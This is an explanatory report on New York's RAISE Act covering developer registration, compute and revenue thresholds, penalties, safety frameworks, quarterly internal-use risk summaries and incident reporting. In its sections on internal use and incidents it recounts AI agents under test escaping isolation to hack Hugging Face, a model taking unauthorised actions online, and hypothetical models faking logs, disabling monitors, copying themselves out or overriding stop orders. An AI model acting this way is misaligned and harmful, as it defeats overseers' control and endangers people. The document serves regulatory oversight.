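The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the section of state law on registration, requires a statement to contain:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York;
- its main owners;
- a first, second and third contact, who take questions about the act from the office and other government bodies.

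A privately held developer must name everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more of it, or who did at any time in the previous five years. Beneficial owners are the people or firms that actually hold a stake, even if the shares are in someone else's name.

Suppose a founder owns 30 percent of a private company, two investment funds own 8 percent each, and hundreds of employees and small investors share the rest. The statement would name the founder and the two funds. If a third fund had sold a 6 percent stake in 2024, the company would have to name it too.

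If the developer's ultimate parent is publicly traded, the threshold rises to 50 percent. A wholly owned subsidiary of a listed company would name its parent, but a listed developer with no majority shareholder would not name any owners. Federal securities law already makes investors disclose stakes above 5 percent in listed companies, which reduces the effect of the higher threshold.

None of the information the act lists is about AI. A developer doesn't have to state how many frontier models it has, how much computing it used or how much revenue it had. But the office can require more than the act lists, and asking for revenue and the number of models would be sensible, since it may need one or both to divide its costs.

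### When a statement goes out of date

A developer must renew its statement every two years, so one that files on 15 December 2026 would presumably have to renew by 15 December 2028. It must renew earlier if ownership of the frontier model changes or if the information it reported changes materially.

Selling a model to another company triggers a renewal even if the seller's shareholders stay the same. If a new investor buys 7 percent of a private developer, the list of owners changes, and that is probably a material change. The act doesn't define "material", so it is less clear whether a second New York office or a new third contact would count.

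The act also gives no grace period for updating a statement. A private AI company that raises money often could have to refile after several of its funding rounds, and delaying would be risky because a large developer needs a current statement to operate in New York.

### The ban on operating unregistered

Under the act, "no large frontier developer may develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in New York, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and pays its share of the costs.

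The ban on developing a model applies before there is any product to sell. Deploying a model means making it available to someone else for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a model to an outside laboratory mainly for testing doesn't count as deployment. The act does not define "operate", but its ordinary meaning would include running a model on the company's own servers for its own staff.

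Some of this activity has to take place in New York. A company that trains a model in Texas, uses it only there and doesn't offer it to New Yorkers may not need to register. It would have to file before selling subscriptions to people in Buffalo.

The payment condition is hard to apply at first because a developer that files in December may not have received a bill by 1 January. Filing should be enough in that case, since there is no "required share" to pay yet, though the act doesn't address this.

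### Registration or licence

A ban on doing business without a document on file at DFS sounds like the licensing systems that DFS also runs. Faridi (2026) reported in *Digital Asset Liquidity Provider B2C2 Obtains New York BitLicense* that in November 2026 DFS granted a virtual currency licence, known as a BitLicense, to the US subsidiary of B2C2, a digital asset trading firm. The subsidiary can now offer certain trades to institutional clients in New York.

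A company that applies for a BitLicense has to wait for a decision while DFS investigates its finances, its experience and the character of the people who run it. DFS can refuse the application, or grant the licence with conditions and revoke it later.

The RAISE Act's registration section sets no standard of competence or safety for developers, and it doesn't authorise the office to approve, suspend or revoke a registration. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) accurately describes the system as a disclosure registration programme that requires corporate information. California's law has no equivalent programme.

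The office probably can't refuse a complete filing. It can prescribe the form, so it could send back a statement that left out a major owner. But once a developer has supplied everything required, it has a statement "filed with the office", which is all the ban requires apart from payment. If the office held up the filing because it disliked the developer's safety framework, the developer could sue in state court under Article 78, the usual procedure for challenging New York agencies.

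The best argument on the other side is that the office decides what information a statement must contain. It could, for example, ask for the safety framework itself, since the New York State Senate's text of the act lists sending frameworks to the office among the requirements the office may consider adding. But the power to demand a document does not include the power to approve it. A rule that counted a filing only after the office judged the framework adequate would add an approval step that legislators left out, and a developer would have a good chance of overturning it in court.

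New York's Administrative Procedure Act defines "license" to include a registration or similar form of permission required by law. A lawyer might use that definition in a dispute over hearing procedure, but it wouldn't give the office any grounds for refusing to register a developer.

A developer can register as easily with a weak safety framework as with a strong one, so the disclosure statement is not, in substance, a licence. A developer's place on the state's list will not be evidence that anyone has found its models safe.

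### Four test cases

Whether a company has to register depends on two numbers, its training computing and its revenue. Engineers often estimate the computing for a language model with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that the developer trains it on. The companies in the following cases are invented.

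**A company above both thresholds.** Company A had $2 billion in revenue in 2026 and offers its model in New York. It trained the one-trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens. Training took about 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is 20 percent over the threshold of 10^26. Company A is a large frontier developer and has to register.

With 15 trillion tokens, the total would be 9 × 10^25 operations, and the company would have no duties under the act despite its $2 billion in revenue. If it later trained the same model with another 2 × 10^25 operations, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and the company would have to register.

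The revenue doesn't have to come from AI, so a supermarket chain or a hedge fund that trained such a model would also be a large frontier developer.

Company B trained its model with 3 × 10^26 operations, more than twice as many as Company A, but had only $120 million in revenue in 2026. It is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it doesn't have to register or pay a cost share unless its affiliates' revenue brings the total above $500 million.

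| Company B's situation | Revenue counted for 2026 | Must it register in 2027? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | $120 million | No |
| Controlled by a company with $300 million | $420 million | No |
| Controlled by a company with $450 million | $570 million | Yes |
| Independent, but its revenue rises to $620 million during 2027 | $120 million | No, but it must from 1 January 2028 |

If the parent hasn't trained a frontier model itself, only Company B has to register. The parent's revenue counts toward the threshold, but that doesn't make the parent a developer.

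The difficult cases involve minority stakes. Suppose a technology company with $200 billion in revenue owns 15 percent of Company B. Company B is far above the threshold if that stake amounts to control, and far below it otherwise. The act defines affiliates in terms of control but doesn't define control. New York's insurance law presumes control at 10 percent of the voting shares, but the RAISE Act doesn't adopt that figure. The office could settle the question with a regulation, and should do so early, because AI start-ups often take money from much larger technology companies.

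Using the previous year's revenue gives a fast-growing company some time to prepare. Company B, in the last row of the table, could pass $500 million in March 2027 and still have nine months before it had to register. Conversely, a company whose revenue fell from $510 million in 2026 to $480 million in 2027 would still count as large throughout 2027.

Companies near the revenue threshold will have to estimate their status on 1 January 2027, because it depends on their 2026 revenue and they won't have closed their books for that year. Registering as a precaution involves little paperwork, but a company that does so could be billed for a share of the office's costs.

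Company C, which had $2 billion in revenue, downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters the original developer has released for others to run and modify. The original developer used 3 × 10^26 operations to train it. Company C fine-tunes it on legal documents with 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold.

Company C probably doesn't have to register. The fine-tuned model may well be a frontier model, because the computing counted under the act includes the original training run. But the act defines a frontier developer by the computing that "the person has used, or intends to use", and Company C used very little. Davis Wright Tremaine reads the act as excluding companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. Fine-tuning isn't on the firm's list, though, so some doubt remains.

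Company C would have to register if it did more than 10^26 operations of its own training on top of the downloaded model, because it would then be a frontier developer with enough revenue for the requirement to apply.

The definitions seem to leave a gap when two companies each do part of a model's training. Suppose one company trains an open-weight model with 8 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company trains it further with 3 × 10^25. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 is enough to make it a frontier model, but neither company has used enough computing to be a frontier developer. The state could argue that the first company's operations count toward the second company's total once it modifies the model, but that reading fits poorly with the phrase "the person has used".

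According to Cozen O'Connor, the version of the act that Hochul signed in December 2025 also covered models made by knowledge distillation if the developer spent more than $5 million on computing. In knowledge distillation, a developer uses a frontier model or its output to train a smaller model with similar abilities. The amended act dropped the distillation clause, so these models are now subject to the ordinary computing threshold.

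A private university in New York with a hospital could easily have $3 billion in yearly revenue. If it trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, it would meet the definition of a large frontier developer. The act exempts New York universities only for academic research, so the exemption probably wouldn't cover selling access to the model as a commercial service. A university in Massachusetts has no exemption, but the act would apply to it only if it had some connection to New York.

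Public universities may have a further defence. The act's definition of a "person" ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests that government bodies were never meant to count as developers.

Empire AI's exemption is broader, because it isn't limited to academic research. The consortium's founders are the Flatiron Institute, a private research institute, and six universities and university systems, including Columbia and the State University of New York, according to EIN Presswire's *Empire AI Consortium to Make NYS a Global Leader in AI*. In that release, the governor's office says it hopes the computing centre will help start technology companies, but those companies would not share the exemption.

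For now, the consortium would have trouble reaching the threshold anyway. Its newest supercomputer cost $40 million, according to the Office of Governor Hochul's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026). If that money bought a thousand chips, each running at five quadrillion operations a second, they would need nearly eight months to perform 10^26 operations, and other researchers couldn't use them during that time.

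### Finding a company that doesn't register

The act gives the office no explicit power to inspect a company's data centre or demand its accounts to find out whether it should have registered. This hardly matters for the best-known developers, because they announce their models. California's law also uses the same thresholds, so the office can identify most of the expected registrants by looking for companies that have published safety frameworks under that law.

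It would then have to check each company's connection to New York, because California's law isn't limited to models developed or operated within the state, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out.

A company that has published nothing is harder to find. Listed companies report their revenue, but many private ones don't. Outside researchers estimate the computing used to train well-known models from their size, training data and hardware, but these estimates can be far off. An estimate of between 7 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations would give the office a reason to write to the company, but wouldn't prove that the company had to register.

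The hardest case to detect would be a company that trained a large model only for its own use. A Manhattan trading firm might do this without telling anyone, and it would have no customers who could report it. The office would probably depend on a tip from an employee. California's AI law protects employees who report dangers, but a New York employee would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The act's public reporting system is for critical safety incidents, not missing registrations, though anyone could still write to DFS.

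The act can apply to developers abroad. If a foreign company releases a model's weights and a business in Albany runs the model, the model is operating in New York. The office could identify the developer easily enough but might struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no staff or property in the United States.

### The penalty of $1,000 a day

A company faces a civil penalty of $1,000 for each day it fails to file a required statement or to correct false information in it. The office can impose the penalty without going to court, but it must first notify the company and hold a hearing.

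A full year without registering would cost a company $365,000. If it missed the 1 January deadline and filed on 1 July 2027, it would owe $181,000, assuming that the count includes the days before the hearing, as the wording suggests. The penalty for a full year is about 0.07 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and less than 0.001 percent for one with $50 billion.

The office can also charge a company an amount equal to the cost share it owes. Without this charge, a company could save money by staying unregistered and paying the daily penalties, since its share could easily be larger. In the earlier example with four developers, an equal share would be $2.5 million, nearly seven times the penalties for a year. The act doesn't make clear whether the charge replaces the unpaid share or is added to it. If it replaces the share, a company that files on time but pays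 late faces no daily penalty and may end up paying only what it already owed.

A company contesting the penalty at the hearing could point to a drafting mistake. The penalty clause applies to anyone who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current filing, but the act defines "frontier model" and "large frontier developer," not "large frontier model." Legislators almost certainly meant a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, and a court would probably read it that way.

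The daily penalty is too small to persuade a large company to register if it has a strong reason not to. Such a company would probably worry more about the publicity of a hearing and the attorney general's power to seek much larger penalties for some breaches of the act. When the portal opened, a spokeswoman said the state could act against companies that fail to register but gave no details, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

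### Who has registered

News reports up to early December 2026 do not name any company that has registered. Infobae gives OpenAI and Anthropic, both obvious candidates, as examples of developers that must do so. But neither the act nor the state's announcement of the portal names any company the law covers, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes.

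The act requires the office to publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed. That duty begins on 1 January 2027 with the rest of the law, so the office isn't at fault for having no list in December. The act sets no date for the first list and no schedule for updating it.

The office must leave the contacts' details out of what it publishes. The act doesn't tell it to withhold owners' names, so it may be able to publish those. Even a list of company names alone would let competitors and journalists see who was missing, which could help a small office find developers it had overlooked.

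## Reviewing safety frameworks and quarterly risk summaries

Once developers have registered, the office will know which companies to watch. It then has to read their documents to learn how they handle dangerous models. Each large developer publishes a safety framework on its website and sends the office a confidential quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using its own models internally.

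The act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which Hochul signed in March 2026, requires the office to review developers' incident reports but not their safety frameworks or quarterly risk summaries. Developers don't have to send the office their frameworks, either. The office could require that by regulation, but until it does, its staff will read the frameworks on company websites. The state still plans to review the frameworks, with help from a new research centre at Binghamton University.

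### What a framework has to cover

A large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles ten things:

- drawing on national standards, international standards and industry best practice;
- setting thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
- applying safeguards based on the results;
- reviewing the results and the safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
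- using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
- protecting the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft and tampering;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure through internal governance that staff carry out these processes;
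- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including from models that get around oversight.

The core of a framework is its thresholds, tests and safeguards, and the act lets the company choose all three. For example, a developer might still release a model that could guide a biology graduate through certain steps in making a pathogen, but add filters on biology questions and tighten security for the model's weights.

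*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had already published safety frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. New York's legislators acknowledged in the act that the major developers had started publishing them voluntarily, but found that not all of them provided consistent and sufficient information.

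A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Suppose a company raises its threshold for dangerous hacking ability on 1 March and the next day releases a model that would have failed under the old one. It could wait until 31 March to publish the change, and until then outsiders would be comparing the model with a framework the company had already dropped. The company might argue that it complied with its framework, since the act doesn't specify whether the published version or the modified one applies in the meantime. The office could settle this with a rule that changes take effect only on publication.

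Developers may redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. It is sensible for a company to redact the exact questions it uses to test for nerve agent expertise, but if a company redacted its thresholds, readers could not tell whether a model had crossed them.

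### What a reader can find on paper

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet California's SB 53. It covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and the risk that a model sabotages its developer's work or escapes control. These risks closely match New York's definition of catastrophic risk, as expected given how much of its text New York took from California. The framework also sorts models into tiers by capability and describes how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents.

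A reviewer would first mark any of the ten required items that the company left out or covered in only a sentence. If the framework was written for California, the reviewer should also look for details that are wrong for New York. For example, a promise to report incidents within 15 days would satisfy SB 53 but not New York's 72-hour rule.

The next step is to compare companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a paper on assessing frameworks from their text, gives a good reason to do this. If one developer publishes detailed thresholds or hires outside auditors, others will find it harder to argue that this is impractical. If every framework has the same gap, it may be because nobody has worked out the technical methods yet. In that case, the office would do better to encourage research than to blame a particular company.

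Vague wording is harder to deal with than a missing item. The sentences in this table are invented.

| Subject | Hard to check | Possible to check | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | "We engage external experts where useful." | "An outside laboratory tests every new model for help with biological weapons." | The transparency report, which must state how far third-party evaluators were involved |
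| Safeguards | "We apply proportionate protections." | "Only vetted customers can use a model above our cyber threshold." | The product itself, by trying to sign up |
| Approval | "Leadership considers safety before release." | "The chief safety officer approves every release in writing." | The company's internal records |

The act requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, which gives the state some leverage over vague frameworks. A framework that covers outside testing in six words arguably doesn't meet that requirement, and the attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that fails to publish a compliant one. But a company that explained at length that it uses no third parties would have a fair argument that it had complied, because it would have described how it handles the subject.

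Comparing documents can also show that a company isn't doing what it promised. When a large developer releases a new model, its transparency report must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the other steps it took under the framework. If the framework commits the developer to outside testing but the report mentions no outside testers, the office has found a likely breach from the documents alone. The developer can put all this in a system card, the long technical document that many companies already publish with a model, so reviewers may have to search for it.

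The office has reason to check whether developers follow their safety frameworks. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation), a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, argues that the top three developers have all retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them in the past two years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is more cautious, but cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly. It also reports that outsiders have done little to check compliance with the frameworks, partly because most are recent and little information is public.

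From January, the law will prohibit a large developer from quietly ignoring its framework, but will let it weaken the framework if it publishes the change and a justification. ARI's broader complaint is that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that is true of the RAISE Act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes a related weakness: AI frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk used in aviation and nuclear power. A nuclear regulator can check whether a reactor design keeps the yearly chance of core damage below a set figure, but the office will usually have no such figure to hold a developer to.

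Defenders of this approach argue that fixed standards would go out of date too quickly. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Anthropic likewise praised California's law for leaving developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures. This is a strong argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a much weaker one against letting a regulator see whether a company ran the tests it chose.

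### Why internal use gets its own filing

A developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, so it can use a new model internally for months without publishing a report. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Narayan (2026) points out that companies' internal models are often more advanced than their public ones and sometimes have fewer safeguards.

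Narayan's example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, and had switched off safeguards that would normally block risky cyber activity. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet, and hacked into Hugging Face.

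The quarterly risk summary is the only routine filing under the act that covers a model like this. DFS guidance makes it due within 30 days after each calendar quarter ends, according to National Law Review. The first full quarter under the law ends on 31 March 2027, so the first summary is due by 30 April. The next two are due by 30 July and 30 October, and the summary for the last quarter of 2027 is due by 30 January 2028. A developer probably doesn't owe a summary in January 2027 for the last quarter of 2026, since the duty won't have existed during that quarter.

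Because of these dates, the summary is a poor way to warn the office of new risks. If a developer found a serious risk on 2 January 2027, it could wait nearly four months before telling the office, unless the risk had already led to an incident that it had to report separately. The summary is more useful as a record of what a company knew. If the act had been in force in 2026, OpenAI's summary for April to June would have been due on 30 July. The office could have read it to see whether the company had considered that agents under test might cooperate to escape.

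A quarterly summary might also contain nothing about catastrophic risk from internal use. The act requires a summary of "any assessment" of that risk but sets no minimum number of assessments, so a company that made none in a quarter could argue that it had nothing to summarise. The office can check the summary against the developer's safety framework, which must describe how the developer assesses internal risks and which the developer has to follow. If a framework requires monthly assessments and the quarterly summary covers only one, the office should ask about the other two. If the framework gives no frequency, that gap is worth raising before April.

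A developer can propose a different schedule in writing, and the office can accept it if it is reasonable. A company that starts using a new model internally every four or five months might offer to file a summary two weeks after each start. The office would learn more from those summaries than from reports tied to the calendar. A request to file once a year would be harder to justify. Because the developer can't change the schedule without the office's agreement, this is one of the few points at which the office can bargain for something better.

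Large developers should have some practice writing these summaries. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) explains that California requires them to send the same kind to a state agency every three months. New York may receive near copies, which would save the companies work. But if the California summaries lack detail, New York's will too unless the office asks for more.

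### Evidence and testing

The act doesn't authorise the office to inspect a developer, audit its records or test its models. Developers must keep the text they redact, but the act doesn't expressly give the office a right to see it. The act also doesn't require developers to keep the test logs behind a risk assessment. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) finds the same gap in state laws on incidents, which don't specify what evidence developers must preserve.

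DFS has investigative powers under other state laws, but those laws mainly concern financial companies, and applying them to an AI developer would stretch their scope. The office's own rulemaking power is more promising. *A. 9449*, the Assembly's identical version of the amendment, lets the office consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. A rule requiring developers to submit the detailed test results behind each transparency report would fit that wording well, but letting state staff enter a company and run their own tests would go well beyond reporting.

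Without any new rule, the office can send questions to a developer's registered contacts. Many companies would answer their regulator, especially if silence looked bad. The office can also test released models as a customer. But a customer can't test an unreleased model, or a released one with its safeguards off, and those tests matter most for finding out what a model can do.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the idea behind California's law and those it inspired in New York and Illinois, which is that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies then verify the companies' claims. The report concludes that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues more bluntly that California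 has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions.

New York is a little better off because it will have an office whose staff can read the filings as part of their job. But reading the filings is only the first step in verifying them, and the state is looking to Binghamton for the rest.

### The centre at Binghamton

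Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research on 10 November 2026, the day the registration portal opened. It is based at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). She had announced it in January with $55 million, made up of a $30 million gift and $25 million in capital from SUNY, according to EIN Presswire's *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton*. Tom Secunda, a Binghamton graduate who co-founded the financial data company Bloomberg LP, led the donors. He also chairs the board of Empire AI, the computing consortium that the centre will use.

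The total is more than five times DIGIT's budget for the year, though the two aren't directly comparable. Capital money usually pays for buildings and equipment, so salaries may have to come mostly from the gift. If the gift had to last ten years, it would provide $3 million a year.

The centre's interim directors are Greg Morrisett, dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, vice president for research at Columbia University, according to ABC Color's *Nueva York crea el primer centro estatal de EE.UU* (2026). Both are computer scientists. It is to bring together about 80 experts from around the state. They will examine, among other things, whether people can manipulate AI systems and whether the systems can produce dangerous results or compromise privacy, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026).

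The Paypers reported that the centre will also work with DIGIT to review developers' safety frameworks. The centre's scientists could bring technical experience that a compliance lawyer lacks, and tell whether a company has set a threshold so high that a model could become dangerous before reaching it.

"The stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word," Hochul said at the launch. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the plan is limited because the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. The act will force them to disclose more, but it won't give the centre access to their unreleased models.

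That criticism is mostly right. The act never mentions the centre and gives it no right of access, so the centre needs a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model. Its researchers can still do more than read, since they can test any model that is on sale and study the internals of any whose weights are public. Empire AI's computers will help mainly with those open-weight models, because a closed model runs on its developer's own machines.

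Developers sometimes let outsiders test models before release, and the act doesn't prevent this. Lending out a model for testing doesn't count as deployment, so a company could let Binghamton test one without first publishing a transparency report, though the companies most willing to do this may be those with the least to hide.

The office must limit access to the confidential summaries to staff with authority to see them, though it may share them with "other governmental entities". Binghamton might qualify because it is a state university. Columbia and Cornell, which runs Cornell Tech, are private, so it isn't clear that either interim director could read a summary in that role. The office could perhaps hire individual scientists as consultants and authorise them that way. It should decide who can read the summaries before the first ones arrive in April.

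### Illinois requires audits

The Paypers and Infobae report that an Illinois law, SB 315, sets requirements on frameworks and incidents similar to New York's and also requires independent audits of whether companies comply. It takes effect at the start of 2027.

An auditor with access to a company's records could check the last row of the table above. If the framework requires the chief safety officer to approve each release in writing, the auditor can ask for the approvals and compare their dates with the release dates. New York's office could only ask the company whether the approvals exist.

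The value of Illinois's audits will depend on who chooses the auditors, what they may see and whether they know enough about AI to understand it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that no standardised external audits of frameworks exist yet, so the first ones will be partly improvised. A compliance audit also has the same weakness as New York's law, because a company that followed a weak framework would pass.

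New York might benefit from Illinois's audit rule without passing its own. Most large developers will probably fall under both states' laws, and the office could write a regulation requiring any company with an audit report under Illinois law to send New York a copy. The proposed successor to the RAISE Act would require audits in New York directly, but getting copies of the Illinois reports would be quicker for 2027.

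### Who else can see the filings

The act exempts incident reports and internal-use reports from New York's Freedom of Information Law, which otherwise lets anyone request state records. But the exemption mistakenly refers to internal-use reports made under section 1421 of the act, when section 1422 requires the quarterly summaries. A journalist could therefore argue that the summaries are not exempt. A court would probably read the clause as legislators meant it, and the Freedom of Information Law has a separate exception for trade secrets. Still, developers may write the summaries more guardedly until someone corrects the reference.

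The office may share incident reports and quarterly summaries with other governments and agencies. In deciding whether to share them, it can consider factors such as the severity of an incident, whether the risk is continuing, whether agencies need to coordinate, and the danger to trade secrets or security. It must consider sending them to the attorney general where appropriate. A shared summary stays exempt from disclosure under New York law, but New York can't control how another state's public records law applies to the copy.

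In September 2026, three days after Hochul introduced Gilman, Narayan proposed that New York share confidential AI safety reports with other states securely through a platform that financial regulators already have. No legislature would need to act. DFS is well placed to try this because state financial regulators routinely exchange records on companies that several of them supervise.

The case for sharing is good. A model that escapes control in a California data centre endangers people in Ohio, and most states have no law that would get them a report about it. Comparing filings would also expose a developer that told New York one thing and California another. But the platform connects financial regulators, and California assigned its AI law to an emergency agency, so the people who most need the reports may not be on it. Each new recipient also gives hackers another target, and a company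 that expects dozens of states to read its summary will be tempted to put less in it. The office could reduce these problems by starting with California and Illinois and sending other states only warnings they can act on.

Federal rules won't replace these filings soon. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes how all three states let developers meet some duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard. In New York, that option covers only incident reports, so a developer using it would still have to publish its framework and file its quarterly summaries.

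The public will learn about the office's work from its annual report, which the act requires from 1 January 2028. The office must send the report to the governor, the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior members of two technology committees. The act doesn't expressly require publication, but a report sent to so many politicians will probably become public. The report must include anonymised, combined information about the incidents the office has reviewed, any changes to the law that the office recommends, and other relevant developments. Anonymity will be hard to preserve if only a handful of companies register and newspapers have already covered the incident.

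The office doesn't have to report anything about its review of frameworks or quarterly summaries, but it may report anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. Without revealing trade secrets, it could state how many frameworks lacked a required item, how many summaries were late and how often it asked developers for more information.

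## Receiving and acting on safety incident reports

Developers file their summaries every quarter, but they have to report a critical safety incident within three days of learning about it. The office may not receive many of these reports, because the act covers only four kinds of event, and three of them involve an actual injury or enormous damage.

### The four kinds of incident

Under the amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

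- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

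For the first category, suppose criminals steal a model's weights, remove its safeguards and use it to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies because of the delay. The developer would have to report that, but not if the hospital recovered in time and no patient was harmed. The theft alone doesn't count, even if the thieves work for a foreign government and take the world's most capable model.

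The second category would cover, for example, an extremist group killing 60 people with a nerve agent it made using a model's expert advice. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an Institute for Law & AI article, Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out that governments will already know about events on this scale. The office could still learn from a report which model the group used, something the police might take weeks to find out.

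A developer must report a loss of control even if it hurts only one person. If an AI agent running a warehouse's robots ignored a command to stop and a robot broke a worker's arm, the developer would have to report it. The developer wouldn't have to report it if the robots wrecked $20 million of stock but hurt nobody. The act doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer could also argue that the robots simply malfunctioned.

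Deception is the only category that can apply before anyone comes to harm. It would probably cover a case in which a model helping to train its successor switched off its monitoring software, wrote false log entries showing the software still running, and copied itself to an outside server. A chatbot that lied to a customer about a refund wouldn't qualify, because the model has to deceive its developer. Tests in which researchers give a model the chance to switch off its monitor are also excluded. If tests counted, the companies that looked hardest for deception would have the most to report.

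The bill legislators passed in June 2025 covered many more events than the final law. According to National Law Review, it included the theft or escape of model weights, critical failures of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorised use of a model. Best Law Firms' *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies* adds a model autonomously doing something that no user had asked for. These events had to show an increased risk of critical harm but didn't have to injure anyone. The sponsors kept their 72-hour deadline in the negotiations with Hochul, but most of the events it had applied to were removed.

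### Who reports, and when the clock starts

Every frontier developer must report safety incidents, including those too small to have to register. The office may not know that a small developer exists or how to contact it, and the act's penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers.

The incident has to involve one of the developer's own frontier models, but it can happen outside the company. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). If an event like that met New York's definition of a safety incident, Anthropic would have to report it, and the reporting period would start when Anthropic learned the facts.

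Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or when it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. A developer therefore can't postpone the deadline by delaying its determination.

The timeline below is invented. A developer uses an AI agent to run the cooling system in its data centre near Albany.

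| Time | What happens | Effect on the deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March 2027, 09:00 | The agent restarts a pump during repairs, and hot water scalds a technician. Managers blame a faulty valve. | None, because nobody has reason to suspect the model |
| Monday, 16:00 | An engineer reads the log and sees that the agent had an order to keep the pump off and overrode it. | The 72-hour clock starts |
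| Tuesday, 11:00 | Engineers discover that the agent also controls pumps at a second site, where people are working, and no longer responds to commands. | The 24-hour clock starts |
| Wednesday, 11:00 | | Deadline for warning the police or another suitable authority |
| Wednesday, 14:00 | The company's safety committee formally concludes that a critical safety incident occurred. | None, because the 72-hour clock is already running |
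| Thursday, 16:00 | | Report due at the office |
| Tuesday 16 March | | Report due in California, if that state's law also applies |

The act joins the two starting points with "or", so the company might claim that the committee's decision gave it until Saturday afternoon. A court would probably disagree. A company nearly always has grounds for a reasonable belief before it reaches a formal conclusion, so the reasonable-belief starting point would be useless if companies could choose the later of the two.

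How quickly the engineer tells someone also matters. Companies generally can't deny knowing what their employees learn in the course of their work, so if the log sat in the engineer's inbox until Wednesday, the company would probably have used up two of its three days. National Law Review recommends a written escalation procedure with backup staff, and a record of when facts became known and who assessed them. It also suggests rehearsing with a simulated incident.

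### Imminent danger

The 24-hour duty applies when a developer finds out that a critical safety incident has put people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The developer must notify an authority suited to the incident, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction, rather than DIGIT. In the pump example, that could be the police or fire service near the second site. If a model had helped someone release a pathogen, a health department might be the better choice.

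The developer must still send the office a report within 72 hours, according to Mondaq. It doesn't have to send the office a copy of the urgent notice, so DIGIT could learn of a dangerous incident a day or two after the local police.

The 24-hour duty doesn't cover some of the emergencies where it would be most useful. It applies only to critical safety incidents, and most events don't become one until someone gets hurt. If a developer learned that thieves had stolen its model weights and planned to attack a water plant the next morning, the duty wouldn't apply, because the theft wouldn't have injured anyone yet. The developer would surely call the police anyway, but the act wouldn't require it to.

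### What the office has to do with a report

The office must set up a way for developers and the public to report safety incidents. A report must give the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

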